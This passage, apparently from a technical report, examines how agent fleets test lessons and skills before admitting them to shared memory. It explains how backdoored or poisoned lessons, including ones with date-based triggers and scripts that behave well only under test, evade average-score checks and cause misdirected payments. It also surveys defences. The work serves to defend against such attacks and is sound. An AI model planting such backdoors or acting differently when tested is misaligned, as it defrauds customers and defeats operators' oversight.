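Suppose the trusted set does include a migrated supplier and the checker notices the wrong account. If agents always pass this task without the lesson and always fail it with the lesson, the measured gain across 50 tasks falls by 2 points. For a lesson with no other effect, this lowers the chance of passing VALVE's threshold from 19% to 4%. But a lesson that also raises success on the other tasks by 5 points would still pass about two-thirds of the time.

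A larger random set makes the failure more likely to occur but harder to see in the average score. If a set of 6,000 tasks included three with the trigger and agents failed all three because of it, the score would drop by 0.05 points, while chance alone typically moves it by 0.2. The operator would need more than 600,000 tasks to detect a 0.05-point drop reliably, by the same calculation that gave 390 tasks for a 2-point change. That is about 100 times as many tasks as it takes to include the trigger once.

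Even an unlimited number of test tasks won't make the test reject the lesson if it does a little good elsewhere. Suppose it also raises success on ordinary invoices by half a percentage point. The fleet then completes 200 more tasks a day and misdirects 20 payments, so the lesson's true gain *g* is positive and admitting it isn't a false acceptance as defined at the start. The success rate counts every failure equally, even though some cost the company far more than others. If an ordinary failure costs €5 of a clerk's time and each misdirected payment is for €1,240, the lesson saves €1,000 a day in clerks' time and loses €24,800 a day in misdirected payments.

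The GitHub skill lowered the average by 5.1 points over all four combinations of model and program, and Han and colleagues classify it as "Ineffective", their term for a skill with no statistically significant effect. It wasn't significantly harmful for Haiku alone either, despite the 22.8-point loss. Their test checks whether a skill's ten results favour one direction more consistently than chance would. If seven results don't change and three get worse, the evidence is like three coin tosses that all land the same way, which happens a quarter of the time, so the test can't show that the skill is harmful, however large the three losses are.

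The same test did detect a skill about Python's asyncio library, which lowered the pass rate by about 17 points. That skill hurt results on eight of its ten tasks and with all four combinations, so the harm showed up in the average. An admission test is much better suited to catching lessons that do such broad harm.

Across the 3,920 comparisons by Han and colleagues, skills raised the average pass rate from 76.6% to 76.9%. But in 118 of them, the agent scored at least 50 points lower with the skill, and in 39 of those the agent's files were missing or in the wrong place. Chance probably explains many of the large losses, since each task ran only once in each condition and large gains were about as common. Chance is a less likely explanation for the misplaced files, at least where a skill gave the wrong location.

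*Trace Evolution Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an agent that learns from its own sessions. In one run, the agent passed 37.5% of its held-out tasks both before and after a round of updating, but after the update it failed 27% of the tasks it had previously passed. An operator who checked only the total pass rate would miss these new failures. The percentages are consistent with a set of 40 tasks in which the agent passed 15 each time, losing four successes and gaining four others.

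Here too, luck could explain some or all of the change. In the same benchmark, an agent whose instructions never changed once dropped from 55% to 30% when it reran the same 20 validation tasks. A single new failure is therefore poor evidence that a lesson causes harm under certain conditions. This is a fair reason to judge lessons by their average effect, which chance failures distort less, but averaging also makes real harm to only a few tasks harder to detect.

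Wang and colleagues, who proposed SAGE's count of wins and losses, criticise SkillOpt's acceptance rule because it uses only the total score. One system in Lin and colleagues' trading benchmark also limits how much worse an update may do on single cases and on groups of cases. Such limits can work only for cases that are in the set and that the checker scores correctly.

### Backdoors in federated learning and in agents' skills

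Researchers in federated learning encountered these problems before shared stores of lessons existed. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could make a shared model give chosen answers on chosen inputs while keeping its normal accuracy. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) showed the same for rare inputs that were unlikely to appear in the training or test data. Reject On Negative Impact relies on average performance, so it is unlikely to detect either kind of attack.

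The result for rare inputs is more troubling for lesson stores. A defender could search for a chosen mark, such as a pattern added to a picture, because it doesn't belong there. But a rare input can be a normal example that seldom comes up, and a model that gets it wrong may just look poorly trained. A planted lesson about an unusual kind of supplier would look equally innocent, so an operator who discovered the damage might correct the lesson as an honest mistake and never ask who had supplied the sessions behind it.

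Luo, Wang and Shu (2026), in *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, found that an attacker who could only submit tasks could plant backdoors in skills written by two automated systems, SkillOpt and Trace2Skill. Ordinary tasks still succeeded at broadly similar rates. Trace2Skill doesn't select its skills by held-out performance, so its results don't show whether an admission test would have stopped the backdoors.

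SkillOpt's results are harder to interpret because, by default, it selects revisions by testing them on held-out tasks. Luo and colleagues say they kept the default settings except for using a single stage of evolution, which suggests that this selection was active. But they report no selection tasks, so it is unclear whether the selection ran and, if it did, whether any of its tasks contained the trigger. They used 40 other tasks, half of them with the trigger, only to score the finished skills.

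If the selection ran on tasks without the trigger, the test never activated the backdoor. If the tasks included the trigger, the selection probably missed the backdoor because the score covered only the requested work, which the backdoor left intact. If the selection didn't run, the experiment shows that these systems can learn a backdoor from their users, but not that a backdoor can pass an admission test.

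## Checks that look for conditional harm before and after admission

A harm that occurs in one task in 2,000 can go unnoticed in an average score, so the operator has to look for such harms separately. The easiest way to start is to read the lesson, because the tester can often learn from it which conditions to create.

### Reading the lesson and building tasks from it

A reader should note the conditions a lesson states, the information it tells agents to trust and the actions it recommends. The supplier lesson names its trigger, the "migrated" mark, and tells agents to trust the latest email. That email can be false and the master file can be wrong, which gives four kinds of task:

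| Account in master file | Account in latest email | Correct result | Result if the agent follows the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Pay | Pays the supplier |
| Garbled | Right | Ask a clerk to confirm, then pay | Pays the supplier without asking |
| Right | False | Pay the account in the master file | Pays the attacker |
| Garbled | False | Ask a clerk and pay nothing yet | Pays the attacker |

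Only the last two kinds reveal the theft, and a clerk has to invent the false emails for them.

AWS warns that encoded instructions and lookalike letters can get past keyword filters even though a model still understands them. It also advises operators to hold ambiguous entries for human review, with a record of the agent, session, time and source. For the supplier lesson, a reviewer could use that record to find the original session, where a clerk confirmed the new account by telephone before the agent paid.

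Reading a lesson takes minutes, but it misses conditions that the lesson doesn't mention and the reader doesn't think of. Few people who read "last year" in a lesson would suspect that two users mean different things by it.

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this work for skills that may be malicious. A language model reads the skill's instructions and scripts, lists behaviour that seems to exceed the skill's purpose, and notes what might trigger it. The system then simulates an environment in which the trigger condition holds. For example, if a document formatter seems to look for passwords when a certain file exists, the system adds that file. If a run never reaches the suspected behaviour, the system reports the test as "unresolved". An operator should do the same, because otherwise a test that never activated the trigger looks like a pass.

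### What a clean result rules out

Suppose agents follow the supplier lesson on *n* tasks with migrated records and no payment goes astray. If the true harm rate on such tasks is *h*, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the operator can rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is

*h* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

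The last two columns below are based on the invented fleet's 20 migrated records a day and the earlier estimate that a task takes four hours to write and check.

| Tasks without harm | Harm rate still possible | Wrong payments a day at that rate | Clerks' hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 2.8 | 80 |
| 59 | 5% | 1 | 236 |
| 299 | 1% | 0.2 | 1,196 |

A random sample would need about 118,000 invoices to include 59 migrated records, so building tasks around the condition takes far less work. Even so, 236 hours is too long to spend on every lesson. The operator could reserve these tests for lessons that affect payments, bank details or deletions, and reuse the tasks for other lessons on the same subject.

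The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and resemble the migrated records the fleet will meet. Changing the amount on one invoice 59 times doesn't produce 59 independent tasks, and if every email is genuine, even 299 tasks can't show how agents handle false ones. A lesson that always makes agents obey a false email will fail the first task that contains one. Large numbers of tasks are more useful for detecting occasional harm, such as when agents usually notice that an email looks suspicious but sometimes don't.

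### Varying the customer, version, date and environment

Some conditions don't appear in the lesson, so the operator should also vary the setting. The credit-note lesson that is correct only for version 4 of the accounting system would fail when an agent used it on version 5. Setting the simulated system's clock to the end of a month or the start of a year can expose lessons that depend on the date, including any that an attacker wrote to take effect after the test. Changing the environment can expose a script that behaves well only when it detects a test system.

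Five types of customer, four dates, three software versions and two environments make 120 combinations. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of settings, which takes 20 tasks here. This would catch a lesson that fails for one type of customer on one version, but it could miss harm that occurs only when three particular settings combine.

### Comparing actions and side effects

Even a task that triggers the harm needs a checker that detects it. For example, 20 tasks might each include a migrated record, the correct account in the master file and a false email, and agents given the lesson would follow it every time.

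| The checker examines | Passes without the lesson | Passes with the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent paid the right amount and closed the invoice | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Which account received the money | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With the first checker, the operator would count 20 clean tasks and conclude that the harm rate was at most 14%, when it was really 100%.

Comparing everything the agents did in the paired runs can also reveal harm that nobody wrote a specific check for. The comparison should include the files the agents opened, as well as the records, payments and emails that the invoice checker already covers. Many differences will be harmless, so somebody has to sort them from the harmful ones.

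SkillSentry reduces this work by running each task four times. The agent works with and without the skill, first in an ordinary environment and then in a matching one that contains the suspected trigger. An effect counts as a violation only if the agent completed it, it doesn't occur without the skill, the skill's contents explain it, and the skill's advertised task doesn't require it. On one benchmark, the system detected 96% of harmful skills and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless ones. A Cisco scanner that only read the skills detected 97% but flagged 54% of the harmless ones. When attackers rewrote harmful skills to avoid detection, SkillSentry still found 76% to 100% of them, depending on the disguise. On another benchmark, a simpler scanner did slightly better overall.

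Those benchmarks contain skills whose effects go beyond their descriptions, but the supplier lesson does only what its text describes. SkillSentry could flag the payment as a violation only if the operator supplied a policy stating which accounts agents may pay.

Agents also break rules in tasks they complete correctly. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) finds at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 customer-service sessions with perfect scores for their final results. That figure overstates the problem, because writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message counts as a violation. An operator that rejected lessons for every such breach would probably admit none. Comparing databases can also miss serious harm. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) points out that the database can be correct even when the agent has misinformed the user.

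A few effects should block a lesson whatever its average score. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) proposes mandatory checks that good performance elsewhere can't offset. For the invoice fleet, these effects could include paying an unconfirmed account and sending one customer's data to another. A single failure on an ordinary task may be bad luck, but agents without the lesson should almost never pay the wrong account, so even one such payment is enough to hold the lesson while staff investigate.

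### Reviewing attached code

A lesson with attached code needs a separate review, because an agent can run a script without reading it and the script may do things the instructions don't mention. *SkillScreen* (2026) screens the text of skills and sends suspicious ones to a person, but leaves behaviour found only in bundled code to other tools. The reviewer should look for network connections, deletions, access to passwords and conditions that depend on the date or user. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) warns that an update can silently change a skill after installation. The operator should therefore store a fixed copy of the code and everything it depends on, and repeat the review whenever either changes.

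*SkillTester* (2026) reports that the security company Snyk audited 3,984 public skills and found critical security problems in 534 and malicious code in 76. These proportions don't apply directly to lessons distilled from a fleet's own sessions. Code review takes skilled staff time and can still miss a harmful branch when the code is long or deliberately confusing. The simplest protection is to refuse code that the lesson doesn't need.

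### Bundled models and undetectable backdoors

Some skills include a small trained model, such as one that sorts invoices. Reading the surrounding code doesn't show what the model's weights do, and checking that the file hasn't been altered can't reveal a backdoor that was there from the start. *BadSkill* (2026) recommends that platforms also check where such models came from, probe their behaviour and monitor them in use.

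However, probing can't feasibly detect every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can add such a backdoor to any classifier. The altered classifier behaves normally unless an input carries a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, a tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers has no practical way to find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ.

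In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model that approves loans. The bank tests the model on applications it held back and finds it accurate. Meanwhile, the company sells applicants tiny changes to their details that guarantee approval, such as different last digits in the amount requested.

A second construction is undetectable even to a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the random numbers used in it. The proof covers two simple kinds of model and doesn't extend to large language models. Both proofs rely on standard assumptions about which calculations are too hard for any computer. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training doesn't remove the signature-based backdoor. Adding random noise to inputs works only if the defender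 knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

These results don't apply directly to a short lesson in plain language. The proofs concern rules hidden in weights, whereas a lesson has to state its rule in words that an agent can follow. Suppose a lesson told agents to obey any email signed with a key the operator doesn't have. The operator couldn't test the lesson with a validly signed email, but could read the instruction and refuse the lesson. The supplier lesson is also readable, but it is still dangerous because its harm comes from a situation its text doesn't describe.

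In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) shows that a common kind of backdoor in weights is easier to uncover. If an attacker installs a trigger only through the labels of training examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that sets it off. This works because the attacker's training procedure can learn the rule again from the defender's examples. But an operator testing a new skill normally has no examples of its trigger, though it might collect some after an incident. The result also doesn't cover the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, which don't depend on labels.

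The safest policy is to accept a bundled model only if the operator's staff trained it on data they trust. If that is too expensive, the operator can limit the damage from a wrong answer, for example by letting the model suggest a category for an invoice but never approve a payment.

### Having customers test the lesson

An operator writes tasks for the conditions it can think of, while its customers already have work that includes others. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, used this variety to detect backdoors in federated learning. After the server merges a round of client updates, the new model goes through these steps:

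1. The server picks ten clients at random and sends them the new model and the last 21 accepted models.
2. Each client runs the models on its own private data. For every class, it calculates how often each model misses that class and how often it wrongly chooses it.
3. The client compares the latest change in these error rates with the changes between earlier models. If the latest change is unusually large, the client votes against the new model.
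4. If at least five clients vote against it, the server discards the new model and keeps the previous one.

The first test used pictures of objects and animals with 100 clients, and the attacker wanted cars in front of striped backgrounds to be classified as birds. The second used handwritten characters with 3,550 clients, and the attacker made the model misread a whole class of characters. None of the clients that checked the model had examples of the backdoor. With these settings, the checks detected every attack and rejected no more than 3% of honest updates. When the server checked alone with its own data, it also detected every attack but rejected 11% to 19% of honest updates on the first dataset.

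Andreina and colleagues also tried an attacker who made each update look normal on his own data, though he couldn't tune it to data he had never seen. Clients and server voting together still caught every attack, while the server alone missed a third of them in two of three data arrangements.

The method has limits even in its original setting. When its history of earlier models was half as long, it missed every attack on handwritten characters. Andreina and colleagues estimate that it tolerates at most three malicious clients among the ten. Sending the earlier models also takes about 200 megabytes per client.

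A more basic difficulty with applying the method to lessons is that it relies on side effects. Changing weights to misclassify some cars tends to disturb the model's other answers, so clients can notice something wrong even if none of their images have striped backgrounds. A written lesson can be much more precise, so customers would detect the supplier lesson only if their own tasks included a migrated supplier and a false email.

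A fleet version would also need a different voting rule. Suppose 2% of customers have migrated suppliers. A random group of ten customers would include at least one of them 18% of the time, and five or more less than one time in a million. Requiring five objections would therefore let through harms that affect few customers. The operator should instead choose customers whose records match the lesson's conditions, and hold the lesson after one well-documented objection. The operator shouldn't reject the lesson automatically, because then any customer could block any lesson.

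Customers would need tasks with reliable answers, agents to run them with and without the lesson, and a safe copy of their systems. The operator also has to protect the votes. *CrowdGuard* (2022), a later federated method, does this by running the clients' checks in secure enclaves, areas of a computer that its owner can't easily tamper with.

### Having several agents judge the lesson

Asking other agents for an opinion is easier than recruiting customers. *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is about agents that mistake their own plausible errors for useful experience. In one example, an agent repeatedly tries to pay for a flight change with a travel certificate, without realising that the rules don't allow it. If the same agent also decides what to remember, it may save this as a good method.

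In their alternative, Execute-Distill-Verify, two agents that use different models attempt the same task, and a third compares the attempts and writes candidate lessons. The first two then vote on each lesson. A lesson that both approve goes into shared memory, and a lesson that only one approves goes into that agent's private memory. The system discards any lesson that neither approves.

On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, this method had an average success rate of 86.6%. Single models with an existing memory method reached 79.0% to 81.9%, and a system that chose a suitable model for each task reached 83.5%. People who audited the stored lessons rated the new method's lessons 4.41 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.72 for the existing method's. They also thought the new method's lessons would do less harm if reused.

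The vote seems to have contributed only a little. On the retail tasks, success was 88.6% with the vote and 87.1% when the agent that wrote the lessons also checked them, a gap that chance could explain. Having a single agent check its own lessons made almost no difference (83.2%, compared with 83.3% without a check). Most of the improvement came from having several agents attempt the task and an independent one write the lessons.

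The voting agents judge a lesson from their experience of the original task and don't test it in new runs. In the supplier example, both agents might have found the right account in the email, so both could honestly approve the lesson. BaFFLe is stronger here because its judges have different data. Different models can correct one another's misreadings of a session, but they can't observe a condition that never arose in it.

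Zhu and colleagues also added wrong but plausible lessons to the existing method's memory, so that they made up 10% of the total, and the method's success rate on retail tasks fell from 82.5% to 77.2%. This test measured the damage from bad lessons already in memory, not how well the vote would keep them out.

### Restricting the lesson to tested settings

A lesson that passed only on version 4 of the accounting system should at first apply only to customers on version 4. The program that retrieves lessons can enforce this by comparing the task with a list of permitted settings, whereas an agent may overlook a restriction that is just another sentence in the lesson. For the credit-note lesson, the list might be:

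> The lesson applies only to version 4 of the software and the model used in the test. It may be used with tools for credit notes, but not with tools for bank details or payments. It expires after 90 days.

The tool restriction follows a rule from Badhe and colleagues' survey that a skill may activate only if the current context permits every tool it declares. The expiry date is there because skill libraries go out of date when tasks, tools and models change, as Li notes.

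Execute-Distill-Verify offers some evidence that restricting where a lesson is used can help. When Zhu and colleagues put every lesson into shared memory, including those that only one agent had approved, success on retail tasks fell from 88.6% to 85.7%. But they restricted lessons by model rather than by customer, and this is one comparison on one set of tasks.

Restrictions make a good lesson less useful, because other customers can't use it until somebody tests it for them. They also depend on facts the system records, and no database field is likely to show what a user means by "last year". They wouldn't make the supplier lesson safe either, because it does its damage in exactly the setting it describes.

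### Releasing the lesson gradually

After these checks, the operator can try the lesson on a small share of real work. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes releasing new versions of an agent at 1% to 5% first, while developers monitor errors, customer satisfaction and transfers to human staff. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a system that starts with new, low-traffic workflows and returns to the previous version if the new one breaches its limits.

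A small release reduces the damage, but it also takes longer to encounter a rare trigger. The figures below are for the supplier lesson in the worst case, where every affected payment is misdirected.

| Share of tasks using the lesson | Migrated records a day | Time for a 95% chance of meeting one | Wrong payments in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 15 days | 6 |
| 5% | 1 | 3 days | 30 |
| 100% | 20 | Under 4 hours | 600 |

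A short trial can end before any supplier complains, and the overall error rate won't reveal the problem either. The operator needs to monitor the particular harm, for instance by raising an alarm whenever an agent pays an account that isn't in the master file.

A trial in *shadow mode* avoids this trade-off. One agent does the real work without the lesson, while another gets the same task with the lesson but acts only in a simulated system. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for robots, in which the new version runs in a parallel simulator. The invoice fleet could do this for every migrated record with only 20 extra runs a day, and have a clerk investigate whenever the two agents choose different accounts. Shadow mode can't reproduce later events, such as a supplier's reply to an email that the agent never actually sent.

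Gradual release works best for catching lessons that are harmful by mistake. An attacker who controls the trigger can wait until the lesson has reached every agent, so the operator has to keep monitoring after the release is complete.

Small losses can also build up as more lessons enter the store. If each new lesson may lower success on foreign-currency invoices by half a point, ten lessons may lower it by five. Lonkar therefore compares important abilities with a fixed earlier version instead of the latest one. The method has so far been tried only in a statistical simulation, without a real agent. An operator can still apply it by keeping an old copy of the store and comparing the current store with it every month.

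### Withdrawing a lesson

To withdraw a lesson quickly, the operator needs to know where it has been used, so each session's log should include the version of every lesson the agent received. When staff discover a harmful lesson, they can switch it off for the whole fleet, list the sessions that used it and check those customers' accounts. They should also suspend and retest any lessons distilled from those sessions.

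Lonkar points out that restoring an earlier version of the store doesn't undo what agents have already done. The bank may not be able to recover a payment, and nobody can unsend an email. For actions like these, the operator needs a control that works even while a bad lesson is active. The invoice fleet could hold any payment whose account differs from the one in the master file until a clerk has phoned the supplier on a number already on record.
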